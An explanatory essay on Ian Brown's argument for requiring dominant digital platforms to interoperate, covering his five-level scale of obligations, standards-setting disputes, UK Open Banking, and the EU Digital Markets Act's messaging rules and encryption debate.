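# Ian Brown on interoperability as a competition remedy, from online platforms to AI markets

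## Why does Ian Brown want dominant platforms to interoperate?

Interoperability is the ability of computing systems, including those of competing firms, to work together. Gmail users can write to people on any other email service, but most messaging apps and social networks do not connect to their competitors in this way. Ian Brown, a computer scientist who works on internet regulation, has argued since at least 2013 that the law should require the largest digital firms to let competitors' systems connect to theirs.

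### Brown and his work

Brown has a doctorate in computer science from University College London and was Professor of Information Security and Privacy at Oxford University's Internet Institute. He was also Principal Scientific Officer in the UK government's digital department, and by 2020 he was a visiting professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) Law School in Rio de Janeiro. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Professor Ian Brown* lists trusteeships at two campaign groups, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group.

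Brown's competition argument grew out of his work with the law professor Chris Marsden. Brown and Marsden (2013), in *Interoperability as a standard-based ICT competition remedy*, called for a legal framework based on technical standards to keep internet markets open. They developed the idea in their book *Regulating Code* and in a short article for technology lawyers, SCL's *Regulating Code* (2013). The article dealt with then-current disputes. Google had barred software that copied an advertiser's campaigns to a rival such as Bing, a rule it dropped to settle a US investigation. Facebook had just blocked Twitter's app Vine from using the function that helped people find their friends. Brown and Marsden wanted regulators to order changes to the code in cases like these, rather than impose multi-billion-euro fines or break-ups. They also thought that data portability, a user's ability to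 take their data from one service to another, was too weak alone, because someone who leaves Facebook with a copy of every photo still leaves their friends behind.

*Interoperability as a tool for competition regulation* (Brown, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the economic case. Its companion, *The technical components of interoperability as a tool for competition regulation* (Brown, 2020), covers the engineering and proposes a five-level scale of obligations. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, funded both papers, which Brown wrote for civil society and parliamentary groups preparing positions on new EU rules. The first paper mainly synthesizes other people's reviews, with some interviews, and is best read as informed advocacy.

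### Why size protects a network

In *Mandated interoperability in digital markets* (2023), the UK communications regulator Ofcom uses email to illustrate the two main forms of interoperability. Horizontal interoperability connects directly competing services, as when an Outlook user writes to a Gmail user. Brown also uses the term for replacing a platform's own component with a rival's. Vertical interoperability connects a platform to a complementary product that runs on it or plugs into it, as when an iPhone owner installs the Outlook app.

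Vertical and horizontal interoperability give firms different incentives. A phone is worth more when it runs more apps, so its maker has a reason to allow most of them, at least until one competes with the maker's own. A messaging firm that connects to a rival removes the best reason to join its own service, because people can then reach its users from the rival's.

The reason is the network effect, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose that 90 people use network A, 10 use network B, and nobody uses both (the numbers are not Brown's), and that a newcomer is choosing between them.

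| The newcomer joins | People within reach before A and B connect | People within reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 90 | 100 |
| B only | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Before the connection, B would have to be a much better product to win the newcomer. Afterwards the choice can turn on price, privacy or design. Existing users gain too, but unevenly: each person on B goes from 9 possible contacts to 99, each person on A from 89 to 99. A's owner therefore gets little from the link and loses its main advantage. (The count treats every contact as equally valuable and assumes that the link carries everything. If it carried text but not calls, A would keep part of its lead.)

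The bottom row of the table is multi-homing, the use of several similar services at once. This gets round the problem, but users must install more apps, manage more passwords and deal with more privacy terms, which they will probably skip. Users who move altogether face switching costs, meaning the money, time or data they lose by changing provider. Drawing on the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, Brown argues that persuading ten connected people to move to an incompatible network is more than ten times as hard as persuading one, because nobody wants to go first and be stranded.

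### The case for duties set in advance

Brown bases his argument on four reviews from 2019 and 2020. Three special advisers to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, wrote one. A panel under the economist Jason Furman wrote another for the UK government, and a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center wrote a third. Brown relies most on the fourth, a study of online platforms and digital advertising by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). He does so with good reason, because the CMA had legal powers to demand information and used them on nearly 120 parties.

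Brown starts with how concentrated online markets are. The Furman panel put the combined UK share of the top two firms at close to 100% in mobile operating systems and online search, and above 90% in social media. The CMA estimated that Google and Facebook took around 80% of UK spending on search and display advertising in 2019. Money and talent had not been enough to enter these markets. Even Google failed with its social network Google+, and the CMA concluded from this that entry with a service similar to Facebook's was very difficult.

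Brown cites the Furman panel against the argument that technology markets correct themselves, as when IBM gave way to Microsoft and Microsoft to the smartphone. The panel noted that antitrust cases against the incumbents had helped bring about those changes, which might never have happened otherwise. Dominant firms also cannot be expected to open up by choice. Facebook had let outside developers build on its data and contacts, but began closing off parts of that access in 2010. The CMA found that Facebook had further shielded itself from competition by controlling, and sometimes degrading, its connections to other social platforms.

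Brown concludes that dominant platforms should have a duty to interoperate before any abuse occurs (lawyers call this *ex ante* regulation), with antitrust enforcement still available afterwards. Ordinary competition law does allow an authority to order interoperability, as the European Commission did against Microsoft. But the authority must first investigate, prove an abuse on the facts of that case and then design a remedy, which has taken seven years in some cases. Brown quotes the economist Jean Tirole's objection that a fine may deter the next offence but does nothing for the entrant that went out of business in the meantime. The Furman panel added that binding orders are static because they fix a solution at one moment, while the technology changes and the market power remains. Brown points to European telecoms, where roughly 25 years of *ex ante* rules helped turn state monopolies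 into increasingly competitive markets.

Only the largest firms should be required to interoperate, because only they have a strong motive to refuse. Microsoft, which sells many products that complement other firms' services, had voluntarily linked its calendar software with Google's and its voice assistant with Amazon's. The CMA went further and proposed that Facebook should have to let a rival's users find their friends on Facebook, with no obligation on the rival in return. In the example above, A would have to open its list of 90 to B, but B would not have to open its list of 10 to A.

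Brown takes his aim from the Stigler committee, which wanted platforms to compete on the user's experience instead of the size of their installed base. Vestager's advisers were more cautious. They recognized that full interoperability would let rivals share the network effect, but warned that it could dampen innovation and give competitors opportunities to collude. Heike Schweitzer, one of those advisers, and Wolfgang Kerber had argued in 2017 that the case for extending interoperability duties from telephone networks to digital platforms was far from obvious. Brown cites their paper fairly, but it makes the "emerging consensus" he describes seem weaker on horizontal interoperability than on the slowness of antitrust.

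### The "super tool" version

Scott Morton, Crawford and colleagues (2021), most of them academic economists, reached a similar position a year later. Their paper, *Equitable interoperability*, called mandated interoperability a "super tool" for preserving competition where network effects are strong. The fuller version, *Equitable Interoperability*, by Crawford, Crémer and colleagues (2023), distinguishes competition *for* a market from competition *in* it. When one firm owns the network, a challenger has to replace it as the monopolist. They argue that this works poorly because a strong enough challenger may never come, the incumbent may buy or suppress it first, and users bear the switching costs if it wins. Several firms can compete for the same users at once if they share the network.

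They use "equitable" to mean that outsiders connect on terms qualitatively equal to those the platform gives its own services. Google's Android fails their test because Google restricts access to valuable apps and features, even though anyone may use the open version of the operating system.

Crawford and colleagues argue for interoperability only on grounds of competition, fairness to business users, and innovation, while Brown also wants it for media pluralism, privacy and Europe's independence from American firms. They say more about enforcement than Brown does and take a harder line. They would let a regulator veto changes to the interface, license the firms that connect, and order a divestiture if a platform keeps evading its duty. Brown and Marsden proposed interoperability in 2013 as an alternative to breaking firms up, whereas Crawford and colleagues rely on the threat of a break-up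 to make interoperability work.

The two camps do agree, but not independently. Brown draws on the Vestager advisers' report, which Jacques Crémer co-wrote, and on the work of the Furman panel, which included Amelia Fletcher. Crémer and Fletcher also co-wrote the "super tool" paper. The Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation supported that paper, and Omidyar employed one of its authors during part of the work. The group acknowledged that they disagreed about whether each proposed remedy would work, and their working hypothesis was that governance would be harder than engineering.

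### Objections

Critics fear that connected services will grow alike, because a shared standard fixes a set of features and changing it means getting everyone to agree. The creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal has complained that upgrades such as end-to-end encryption spread slowly in federated systems, where many independent providers connect as they do in email. Brown accepts the risk but cites the CMA's observation that the features in question, such as words, pictures and videos, are hardly new. Platforms could keep inventing features, which would enter the standard only once they had become common. This answer works for mature functions but is less convincing on security, where an old function may need a quick repair on every connected system.

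A related worry is that interoperability weakens the incentive to invest. Frontier Economics' *Interoperability in Consumer IoT* (2022), a study of connected household devices commissioned by Huawei, argues that firms with closed systems develop bold new products as they compete to lead the market. It argues that once their systems connect, rivals gain part of the benefit of any improvement and can free-ride on services such as maps and email that platforms built at their own expense. Brown replies that competition to lead a market spurs innovation only if a challenger has some chance of winning, and that network effects make that chance small. Crawford and colleagues add historical examples, such as the cordless phones and answering machines that followed after US regulators let households plug their own equipment into the telephone network. But most of their examples involve complementary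 products, so they support vertical interoperability better than a link between two competing networks. Ofcom judged that a mandate might reduce innovation by the incumbent and increase it among outsiders, and saw more risk where the technology is immature.

Compliance is also costly. Firms must agree on design, security and privacy, and keep agreeing as their products change. Frontier Economics notes that even something as simple as the shipping container took over a decade to standardise in the United States alone. Brown concedes that development cost is one genuine reason why firms limit connections. He would keep the expense down by imposing the duty on only a few very large companies and letting regulators choose lighter obligations before heavier ones, but how much those companies would pay remains unclear.

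Kerber and Schweitzer made a different argument, that no mandate is needed if people already use several apps, because they have connected the networks themselves. Brown's best evidence against this is the CMA's finding that nearly everyone on smaller social platforms also used Facebook, while far fewer Facebook users visited any given rival. This pattern of using several platforms, known as multi-homing, leaves Facebook indispensable.

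The hardest objection to answer for social media may be about data. A contributor to Competition Policy International's *TechREG Interoperability November 2022* (2022) argued that a proposed US interoperability law would probably fail because Facebook's parent, Meta, also has an advantage in the user data it uses to select engaging content. A rival could connect to every Facebook user and still offer a duller feed. The failure of Google+ is some evidence against this objection, since Google had plenty of data, though it did not have Facebook's record of who responds to whose posts.

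### What the EU enacted

Brown's policy paper appeared in November 2020, a month before the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Act, which became law in 2022, follows the model he favoured by imposing duties in advance and only on the largest firms. It calls these firms gatekeepers because they control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a firm qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must also be one of the Act's core platform services, which include search engines, social networks, messaging, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

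Article 6(7), one of the two provisions that matter most here, covers vertical interoperability. It requires a gatekeeper to give other firms' services and devices free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own products use, where it controls those features through a designated operating system or virtual assistant. The Commission's original draft covered only "ancillary services" such as payments. Crawford and colleagues had criticised that draft as too vague and urged a much wider power.

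Article 7 requires horizontal interoperability for messaging. When another provider asks, a designated messaging service must connect to it free of charge. The service must support text, images, video and other files between two people within six months of the gatekeeper's designation, group chats within two years, and voice and video calls within four. Marc Bourreau and Jan Krämer, the economists who wrote CERRE's *Implementing the DMA* (2024), doubted that this would clearly help competition. People who can reach everyone from one app have less reason to try a second, and gatekeepers may connect to each other as well as to newcomers, which could make them even more central. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, received support for the project from members including Apple, Google and Meta, though the authors state that the views are their own. Article 7 does not cover social networks, which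 Brown's 2020 proposals included alongside messaging.

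## What has to be built, and how far can an obligation go?

A law can require Facebook to connect to its rivals, but someone still has to decide what passes between the systems, in what form and on whose authority. Brown addressed these questions in a technical paper in September 2020. He reviewed the technical literature and held ten semi-structured interviews with software developers, platform operators, standards experts, officials, academics and campaigners.

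Ten anonymous interviews cannot show what engineers in general think, and Brown does not explain how he chose his interviewees. Most of those he quotes work for standards bodies or small firms, or write free software, and have reason to favour open standards. Engineers from the platforms appear only briefly. Brown also did not build anything or estimate any costs. The paper is therefore better evidence of how connections go wrong than of how often they do or how much it costs to fix them.

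### The parts, and how they fail

When Brown asked his technical interviewees for a minimum standard of interoperability, all of them named open APIs or protocols as the essential element. An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software request data or functions from another, and the firm that provides an API usually designs it. A protocol is an agreed set of messages that systems exchange to communicate. A phone's mail app can fetch messages from Gmail through Google's own API, or from most providers through IMAP, a protocol set by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

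The owner of an API can change it. Vestager's advisers noted that a platform may give competitors a more limited API than its own services use, and that many platforms had discontinued APIs as they grew. An engineer at a small firm therefore preferred protocols, which both sides have to agree to. France's digital advisory council, the Conseil national du numérique, also preferred a common protocol for large platforms. However, a standards expert admitted that a company with its own API can outpace its competitors while a proposal at a standards body is still going through checks on accessibility and translation.

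A regulator that requires only an API can still set terms for it. London's Office of Technology and Innovation drafted terms for councils that buy software, which say the API should cover every significant function, answer queries on live data, and come with documentation at no extra charge. Jan Krämer, the economist who co-wrote *Implementing the DMA*, later recommended in a report for CERRE that operating system owners give developers minimum notice before changing an interface.

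Two systems can exchange messages without error and still fail to work together. Syntactic interoperability means they use the same format, and semantic interoperability means they attach the same meaning to the contents of a message. For example, one service might label a recording a "vocal message" while another expects an "audio attachment". The file arrives intact, but the receiving program can't process it because no rule connects the two labels. The engineer who gave Brown this example concluded that a standard needs an ontology, a classified dictionary of everything the services handle. Two standards experts added procedural interoperability, which covers the steps around the exchange, including paperwork and what happens when two requests collide. A start-up developer wanted standard contracts for these steps as well.

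ActivityPub, a protocol for social networks, shows how hard it is to define a shared vocabulary for different services. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it, and the Twitter-like service Mastodon uses it to connect independently run servers. It already handles posting, subscribing and notifications. Its designers left it open-ended because they could not foresee every use, but services that add their own extensions become less compatible with each other. Dennis Schubert, a developer, suggested a strict compulsory core plus optional extensions that each server can detect in the others.

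Shared formats also do little if a firm will not release the data. In the mid-2000s banks had a standard format for financial records, yet few let customers export their records, until a start-up called Mint wrote software that copied the figures from the banks' web pages. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, now gives people a right in many cases to a machine-readable copy of data that they supplied or that a firm observed about them. This right does not cover data the firm inferred, which the CMA thought was an important source of the big platforms' market power. One computer scientist called portability through the user "fundamentally useless" because data can become corrupted on the way. He or she wanted firms' systems to exchange it directly, which again requires APIs and protocols.

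With a personal data store, users keep their data on their own device or encrypted on a remote service, and let firms query it. In one design, Databox, firms send their software to the store, so they never need to hold the data. The CMA thought people were unlikely to sign up without a reward paid for by advertisers, and advertisers were unlikely to take part until enough people had joined. A successful store could also become a new bottleneck.

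All of this assumes that a rival's software can run properly on the user's phone. Device neutrality is the principle that a firm controlling a device or its operating system should not favour its own services on it. Brown takes his account of the problem from Krämer (2019), in *Device Neutrality*, a paper for an event supported by Qualcomm and by the French telecoms regulator ARCEP, which had itself raised the issue. Krämer lists ways to discriminate at four layers:

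- **Hardware:** the firm could stop users installing another operating system, or reserve a chip or sensor for chosen apps.
- **Operating system:** it could pre-install its own apps and restrict their removal, or let only those apps respond to a voice command or run in the background.
- **Browser:** it could set the default search engine, slow down certain sites, or delay web standards that would let a website do the work of an app.
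- **App store:** it could hold up a rival's approval, make its app hard to find, or require it to use the store's payment service.

Krämer calls these examples hypothetical and does not judge whether they are harmful. There may be security reasons for some of them, and selling privileged access may help a firm recover its investment. He also explains why the rules for internet providers do not carry over easily. A provider can treat all traffic equally by sending data in the order it arrives, but there is no equally simple rule for sharing out a phone's battery or the best place on its screen.

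The last component is identity. OAuth 2.0, an IETF protocol, lets someone authorise a printing service to fetch photos from their Facebook account without giving it their password. OpenID Connect builds on it so that a website can accept another provider's confirmation of who the user is. The protocols are open, but many sites accept only a few large providers, and one developer argued that sites should have to accept any provider. The same developer thought eIDAS, the EU's official identity scheme, was far too bureaucratic for ordinary logins, which they estimated make up about 90% of the total.

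### Five levels of obligation

Brown arranges the possible interoperability duties on a scale from 0 to 4. Higher levels give users more freedom but may need more regulation and harder engineering. He suggests the lower levels for firms with a substantial market share and the higher levels for dominant firms.

In the table below, Alice begins on Facebook and ends on Huddlr, an imaginary network from a CMA mock-up, while her friend Bob stays on Facebook. (The levels are Brown's, but Alice's progress and the third column are not.)

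| Level | What becomes possible | What Facebook no longer controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Platform-permissioned vertical interoperability | Alice posts to Facebook from a photo app that Facebook has approved | Nothing, since it can withdraw approval |
| 1. Open vertical interoperability | Alice connects any app to her own account, including one that copies her posts to Huddlr as she writes them | Which developers may serve its users |
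| 2a. Public interaction: publication | Anyone can follow Alice's public posts in a news reader, without a Facebook account | Where people read public posts, and the adverts beside them |
| 2b. Public interaction: messaging | Anyone who can identify Alice can message her from another service, as with email | Who can reach its users |
| 3a. Private interaction: sharing | Alice shares an album with an aunt who has no account | The need to join in order to see private posts |
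| 3b. Private interaction: messaging | Alice approves a friend on Huddlr, who can then message her or a group she runs | The need to join in order to enter private conversations |
| 3c. Private interaction: social graph | Alice lets Huddlr find which of her Facebook contacts also use it and send them requests | Exclusive use of the contact list |
| 4a. Horizontal interoperability: componentisation | Alice replaces Facebook's ranking of her feed with another firm's | What she sees, and in what order |
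| 4b. Horizontal interoperability: seamless interaction | Alice closes her Facebook account and still swaps posts, photos and comments with Bob | Its hold over people whose friends are there |

Level 0 is roughly the position in 2020, and it left developers exposed to platforms' decisions. One of the connections Facebook degraded was its function for posting from other services, in August 2018. Level 3c would have settled the dispute over Vine. Brown expects 4a to be the most technically complex level and 4b to do the most to reduce network effects. The CMA agreed that 4b might be the most effective measure in the long term, but it worried that services would become more alike, recognised that the rules would need much more design work, and found little support among existing firms. Performance also suffers. A standards expert told Brown that if every friend's posts sit on a different server,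 the user's app has to contact each server in turn and depends on all of them.

In a footnote, Brown says it would be more precise to think of the numbered levels as a space with several dimensions. Some dimensions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data is public or private, and whether a rival needs permission, can write as well as read, and can reach other people's accounts. Others, such as technical complexity and effect on the market, are matters of degree. A higher number therefore doesn't always mean more access to other people's data. Replacing a phone's default browser counts as 4a, although it need not expose anyone else's data, while 2b opens Alice's inbox to strangers and probably to spam. A regulator would have to specify more than "level 3" in an order.

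The technologist Robin Berjon looked for a canonical definition of horizontal and vertical interoperability and found none. He describes vertical interoperability as one system running "on top of" another. That description would fit a replacement browser on a phone, which Brown calls horizontal.

### Who writes the standard?

Under EU law, only three organisations can produce formal European standards. The most relevant here is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which is responsible for the GSM mobile standard. The IETF and W3C, which produced the standards behind email and the web, are not among the three. Brown's interviewees disagreed sharply about which body to trust.

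A former official called ETSI slow and captured by commercial interests. The official said Facebook would hate a mandatory standard but, as a second best, would love ETSI to take the lead, because the company "could pack and delay for years". A developer at a small firm still wanted something more European. In the developer's experience, the IETF's mostly American engineers take a government's request as a bad sign, and W3C is even more dominated by the big platforms. A standards expert replied, in effect, that none of these systems is regional and that a separate European version would alienate everyone else. A computer scientist pointed out that governments have seats in the older telecoms bodies but not at W3C, where developing countries often have no firms to represent them either.

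Brown does not choose among the proposals. He notes that EU law already sets conditions of openness, consensus and transparency that could help the Commission to recognise IETF or W3C standards. One expert suggested that the law should refer to a recognised specification and require fresh recognition whenever the specification changes, as happens with accessibility rules. This looks the most workable of the proposals, because engineers would draft the specification and a public authority would keep a veto, but waiting for fresh recognition could delay an urgent security fix.

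Whichever body does the work, a large firm can stall it without openly opposing it. Brown's interviewees described firms that sent huge numbers of staff to meetings, or had an incentive to keep the standardised functions to a minimum. Other firms stopped taking part. Do Not Track is a browser signal that asks websites not to follow the user. One expert recalled that American firms took part in W3C's work on it only while US legislators threatened a law, and that once the threat had gone, "the room was empty". Microsoft helped to create Cascading Style Sheets, the standard for how web pages look, then left the working group when its browser became dominant. It returned after the Commission had investigated and fined it. Another interviewee saw companies working to ensure that nothing happened in the SWIPO talks on cloud switching.

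These are participants' recollections, and the expert who told the Microsoft story credited a change of strategy more than the fines. Still, they suggest that voluntary standard-setting needs a credible threat of legislation behind it. An engineer wanted an independent regulator to set the requirements and check the results, but accepted that large firms would then try to capture it. The web's history complicates this, because browser makers unhappy with W3C's pace set up a rival group, WHATWG, and gradually took over the HTML standard. A free software developer called the group "pretty much a cartel", but credited it with keeping the standard continually updated and nearly always compatible with older pages.

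### Open Banking as a test

Brown argues that somebody must also check whether each firm's system meets the standard, and gives the UK's Open Banking scheme as an example. In 2017 the CMA ordered the country's nine largest current account providers to set up and fund a body to write common APIs. With a customer's consent, another firm's app can use these APIs to read the account or make a payment. The body also tests the banks' systems and publishes figures on how they perform.

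The scheme works, but it was much harder to run than the CMA expected. According to Baker's *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (2022), the CMA had allowed about two years and expected the new body and its trustee to cost the industry no more than £20 million. After more than five years the project was still going, and the body had cost over £150 million. The trustee both chaired the body and monitored the banks' compliance, and for most of one trustee's tenure the body's board had only two members. An independent investigation in 2021 found that the body had not been properly managed.

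Kirstin Baker was a non-executive director of the CMA, so her review was internal, but it was not flattering. She judged the technical work a success, with over five million users and more than 300 enrolled providers by 2022. She also defended the CMA's decision to set principles and leave the specifications to the new body, because nobody could have written them in advance. But that decision also left the parties arguing over what the order covered. Most of this effort went into something close to level 1 on Brown's scale, since customers were connecting their own accounts to outside services.

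Open Banking's effect on competition has been uneven. *The UK's Midata and Open Banking programmes* (Brown, 2022) found that the scheme had enabled hundreds of firms to offer complementary financial services but had so far done less for direct competition with the established banks. Bowman had warned in *Why Data Interoperability Is Harder Than It Looks* (2021) that such schemes may not lead more people to switch their core service, although he had co-written a proposal for a similar remedy in the electricity market. An article in Lawfare likewise found that the dominance of large banks had limited how far open banking could spread power. Open Banking is good evidence that a regulator can get competing firms to build and maintain a common interface, but it is weak evidence for level 4b because people could already send money to customers of other banks, so the scheme had no network effect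 like Facebook's to overcome.

### Who may connect?

The main objection concerns security and privacy. When Alice lets Huddlr read her contact list, Huddlr may also get Bob's details without his agreement. Encryption can hide what Alice and Bob write to each other, but the services involved may still learn who wrote to whom and when. Brown also notes in his policy paper that, under the GDPR, a firm can sometimes process a third party's data on the ground of "legitimate interests", but not information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, which private messages often contain. He thinks a specific legal provision might be necessary, together with detailed rules for the firms that receive the data. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, supported mandatory open interfaces in principle but warned that, done poorly, they could jeopardise privacy, security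 and the resilience of systems.

One response Brown describes is to admit only organisations that have agreed by contract to meet security and privacy requirements, perhaps with independent certification. Open Banking makes this compulsory, and Facebook has proposed something similar for data portability. Several interviewees approved. An official thought the risks were manageable with a finite set of participants, and a former official did not think it unreasonable for one firm to require others to obey data protection law, unless the requirement was a pretext.

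A developer at a small firm feared that Facebook would use certification to avoid connecting at all, or to connect only with a few large companies that might form a cartel with it. A free software developer objected to API keys, the codes a platform issues to approved developers. Anyone who modified a program would have to apply for a new key, so people could no longer freely adapt the software they use. Open Banking has this limitation because it admits authorised providers but not a customer who has written a program to check their own balance.

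The objection shows that certification is in tension with Brown's scale, because level 1 begins where outside services no longer need the platform's permission, and certification makes them need permission again. If Facebook sets the conditions, Alice is effectively back at level 0. If a public body sets them, Facebook loses its veto, but a hobbyist who runs a small server may still be shut out. Brown's paper leaves the disagreement unresolved, though the free software developer did suggest separating the program on a user's device from the server it connects to. A regulator could then certify services that hold other people's data, but not software that people run for themselves. This would help at level 1, but less at level 4b, where even a hobbyist's server holds messages from other people.

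The small-firm developer's model was email, where a sender needs no certificate from the recipient's provider. But email has informal gatekeepers. Spamhaus, a spam-detection service, handled the addresses of individually run mail servers in a way that caused Brown problems that took months to resolve.

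## What has the Digital Markets Act achieved for messaging and AI assistants?

The DMA has tested Brown's argument in two markets. Article 7 obliges WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to connect to competing messaging services, and a Commission decision of 16 July 2026 under Article 6(7) obliges Google to open Android to competing AI assistants. The messaging obligation has had longer to produce results.

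### What Meta must offer

Meta is the only gatekeeper with a duty under Article 7. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, Meta must publish a "reference offer" with its technical specifications and terms, and meet any reasonable request to connect within three months. One-to-one messages had to be available on WhatsApp from 7 March 2024 and on Messenger, after an extension, from 7 September 2024. Group chats followed on both a year later, and calls are due on 7 September 2027. Smaller services can ask to connect but don't have to.

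Article 7 is closest to level 3b on Brown's scale, where a user accepts private messages from someone on another service. Brown did not make this placement himself. Article 7 does not reach level 4b, seamless interaction, because it covers only a list of basic functions.

Brown told Formicola (2022), in *Interview with Ian Brown*, that he had tried to persuade members of the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, to include a broader interoperability duty in the Act. He predicted that the messaging provision would "really make a difference". In his report for OpenForum Academy, *Private Messaging Interoperability In The EU Digital Markets Act* (2022), he wrote that by mid-2024, users of open-source apps such as Element should be able to send encrypted messages to friends on much larger services such as WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage.

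### Can encrypted services connect safely?

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so the sender's device encrypts each message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. WhatsApp still sees metadata, such as the sender's internet address and the time. When the EU institutions agreed on Article 7 in March 2022, several security experts warned that connecting encrypted services would weaken them. Pixel Envy's *The Possible Impact of the Digital Markets Act on Messaging Privacy* quotes Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who thought it absurd for a law to simply order total interoperability with no privacy or security risk.

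Brown, who had written his doctorate on end-to-end security and had campaigned for encryption since he was an undergraduate, replied within days in a blog post, *Key points on DMA interoperability and encryption* (2022). His main point was that the Act imposes the interoperability duty only to the extent that the gatekeeper's level of security, including end-to-end encryption, is preserved. On his reading, WhatsApp would never have to add an unencrypted feature, and it could refuse to send a disappearing message to a service that might not delete it. The Commission could also extend the deadlines if security required it. Brown conceded that WhatsApp might need metadata from the other service to fight spam, which raises a privacy problem, but the Act limits this exchange to what is strictly necessary.

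The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that supports interoperability, was much less confident. It called encrypted messaging a tough place to start and thought the security problem might be impossible to solve. It also thought the deadlines were far too short. Meta had announced in March 2019 that it would connect and encrypt three of its own messaging products, and three years later still had not finished. EFF wanted the Commission to delay enforcement, for very long periods if necessary, and to exclude any service that scanned messages on the user's device. But it warned that dominant firms could use security as a pretext for keeping rivals out.

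Blessing and Anderson explain in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) that encryption protects a message sent between apps only if the sender's app has the right key. Suppose Alice uses a small messaging app and Bob uses WhatsApp. To write to Bob, Alice's app needs his public key, a code that lets anyone encrypt a message that only Bob's device can read. Each provider keeps a directory of its own users' keys, so Alice's app has to trust the key that WhatsApp supplies. If someone has tampered with the directory, her app may use a key that lets someone other than Bob read the message.

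When messaging apps connect to each other, users need to know who is contacting them from another app. WhatsApp asks its users for a phone number, but the Swiss app Threema identifies people by a random code and requires no personal details. Blessing and Anderson ask whether WhatsApp could refuse to connect to such a service on security grounds. If it could, smaller apps might start requiring real identities, which would harm dissidents and others with good reason to stay anonymous.

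Blessing and Anderson agree with Brown that encrypted services can interoperate, but they disagree with him about how many security problems the Act's safeguard solves. The "level of security" it protects could include how an app replaces its keys, controls spam and fixes bugs, and a gatekeeper would have to audit the other service or trust its claims. Users would also depend on the competence of every service their contacts chose. Brown's reading shows that the law does not require WhatsApp to abandon encryption, but interoperability would still create these new dependencies.

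### Three ways to build the connection

The law leaves the technical design of interoperability to the gatekeeper. In *Architectural options for messaging interoperability* (Educated Guesswork, 2023), Eric Rescorla, a protocol engineer then at Mozilla, compares three options. A gatekeeper could supply a software library for competitors to build into their apps. This hides the complexity from competitors, but they take on the library's security flaws and must wait for the gatekeeper to fix them. It could instead publish its interfaces and let competitors write their own code, which they would have to do again for each gatekeeper. With a common protocol, they would write the code only once.

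Rescorla favoured common protocols, partly because of group chats. If Bob's app can talk separately to Alice on iMessage and Charlie on WhatsApp, it can't put all three in a working group unless iMessage and WhatsApp can also exchange messages with each other. Bob will probably blame his own app. Rescorla proposed using existing standards for encryption and message formats straight away, and filling the gaps with gatekeepers' own interfaces until standards were ready.

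He also warned against reading too much into demonstrations. He had helped make video calls work between the Firefox and Chrome browsers, spending days in a room with Google's lead engineer. The first public demonstration came in early 2012, but Firefox did not work with Google Meet until 2018. Both companies wanted that project to succeed, whereas a gatekeeper has little reason to help.

Blessing and Anderson thought that published interfaces were more practical within the DMA's deadlines. Brown had also expected gatekeepers to use them, and Meta did. Because the Commission has designated no other messaging company, rivals do not yet have to build a separate connection for each of several gatekeepers, but they still have to work with a system that Meta designed and controls.

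### Two small services

The first two services connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, 20 months after its deadline for allowing such connections. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its review of the DMA, identifies them as the start-ups BirdyChat, which is part of a set of productivity tools, and Haiket, which specialises in voice messages and transcribes them. Other messaging services had expressed interest but had not connected.

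Element was among the services that had not connected. Its developers objected that Meta wanted to know whether each user was in the EU, which Element does not track, and said they had struggled to fund the work. Signal had decided not to seek a connection. Brown expected the Act to cover iMessage, but the Commission did not designate it, so Apple has no duty to connect it to other services.

BirdyChat says that its own users need only enter a phone number to message someone on WhatsApp, and that the messages are encrypted end to end to WhatsApp's standard. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) promises to maintain encryption and other privacy guarantees only "as far as possible". So Brown appears to have been right that the engineering was feasible, at least for basic messages.

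WhatsApp users cannot receive messages from other apps until they turn on third-party chats. A reviewer for the Swiss retailer Digitec found the setting off by default and considered the feature largely useless for that reason. The reviewer could not test the connection in Switzerland, where the DMA does not apply, and could only join a waiting list for Haiket.

The default matters because it restores most of the network effect that Article 7 was supposed to remove. In the earlier example, a full connection let a newcomer to network B reach 100 people instead of 10. If only one in ten of network A's 90 users turned the connection on (an invented rate), the newcomer would reach 19. There is a reasonable case for asking people first, since their metadata will go to a company they may never have heard of. But a newcomer to BirdyChat still has to persuade each friend to change a setting, even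 if that is easier than changing apps.

Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can tell how much this has mattered. The Commission says it monitors take-up, but its account of Article 7 contains no user numbers. The two launches show only that two small firms wanted to connect, though the Commission says they confirm demand for interoperability. It also concludes that it is too soon to judge the effect of Article 7. Brown's 2022 timetable was too optimistic, and there is still no public evidence for his prediction that the provision would make a difference.

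### Should social networks have come first?

The European Parliament wanted both messaging services and social networks to interoperate, but the Council's version of the law included neither. Commission officials drafted a non-paper on the issue to help the two sides compromise. The final law covered only messaging, though Parliament secured a promise that the Commission would reconsider social networks in its first review, due in 2026.

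In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Pushing the Boundaries of Antitrust Law* (2023), Brown said that the European Parliament had been right to ask for interoperability in both messaging and social media. His interviewer had raised the view of Cory Doctorow, the writer and digital rights campaigner, that the EU might have done better to begin with social media. Brown could see the argument, because most people broadcast their tweets to the world and so have fewer privacy concerns about them than about WhatsApp messages. But he said that secure messaging between services was "perfectly possible". He also thought the case for including social networks was stronger because Twitter had recently become much worse but kept most of its users.

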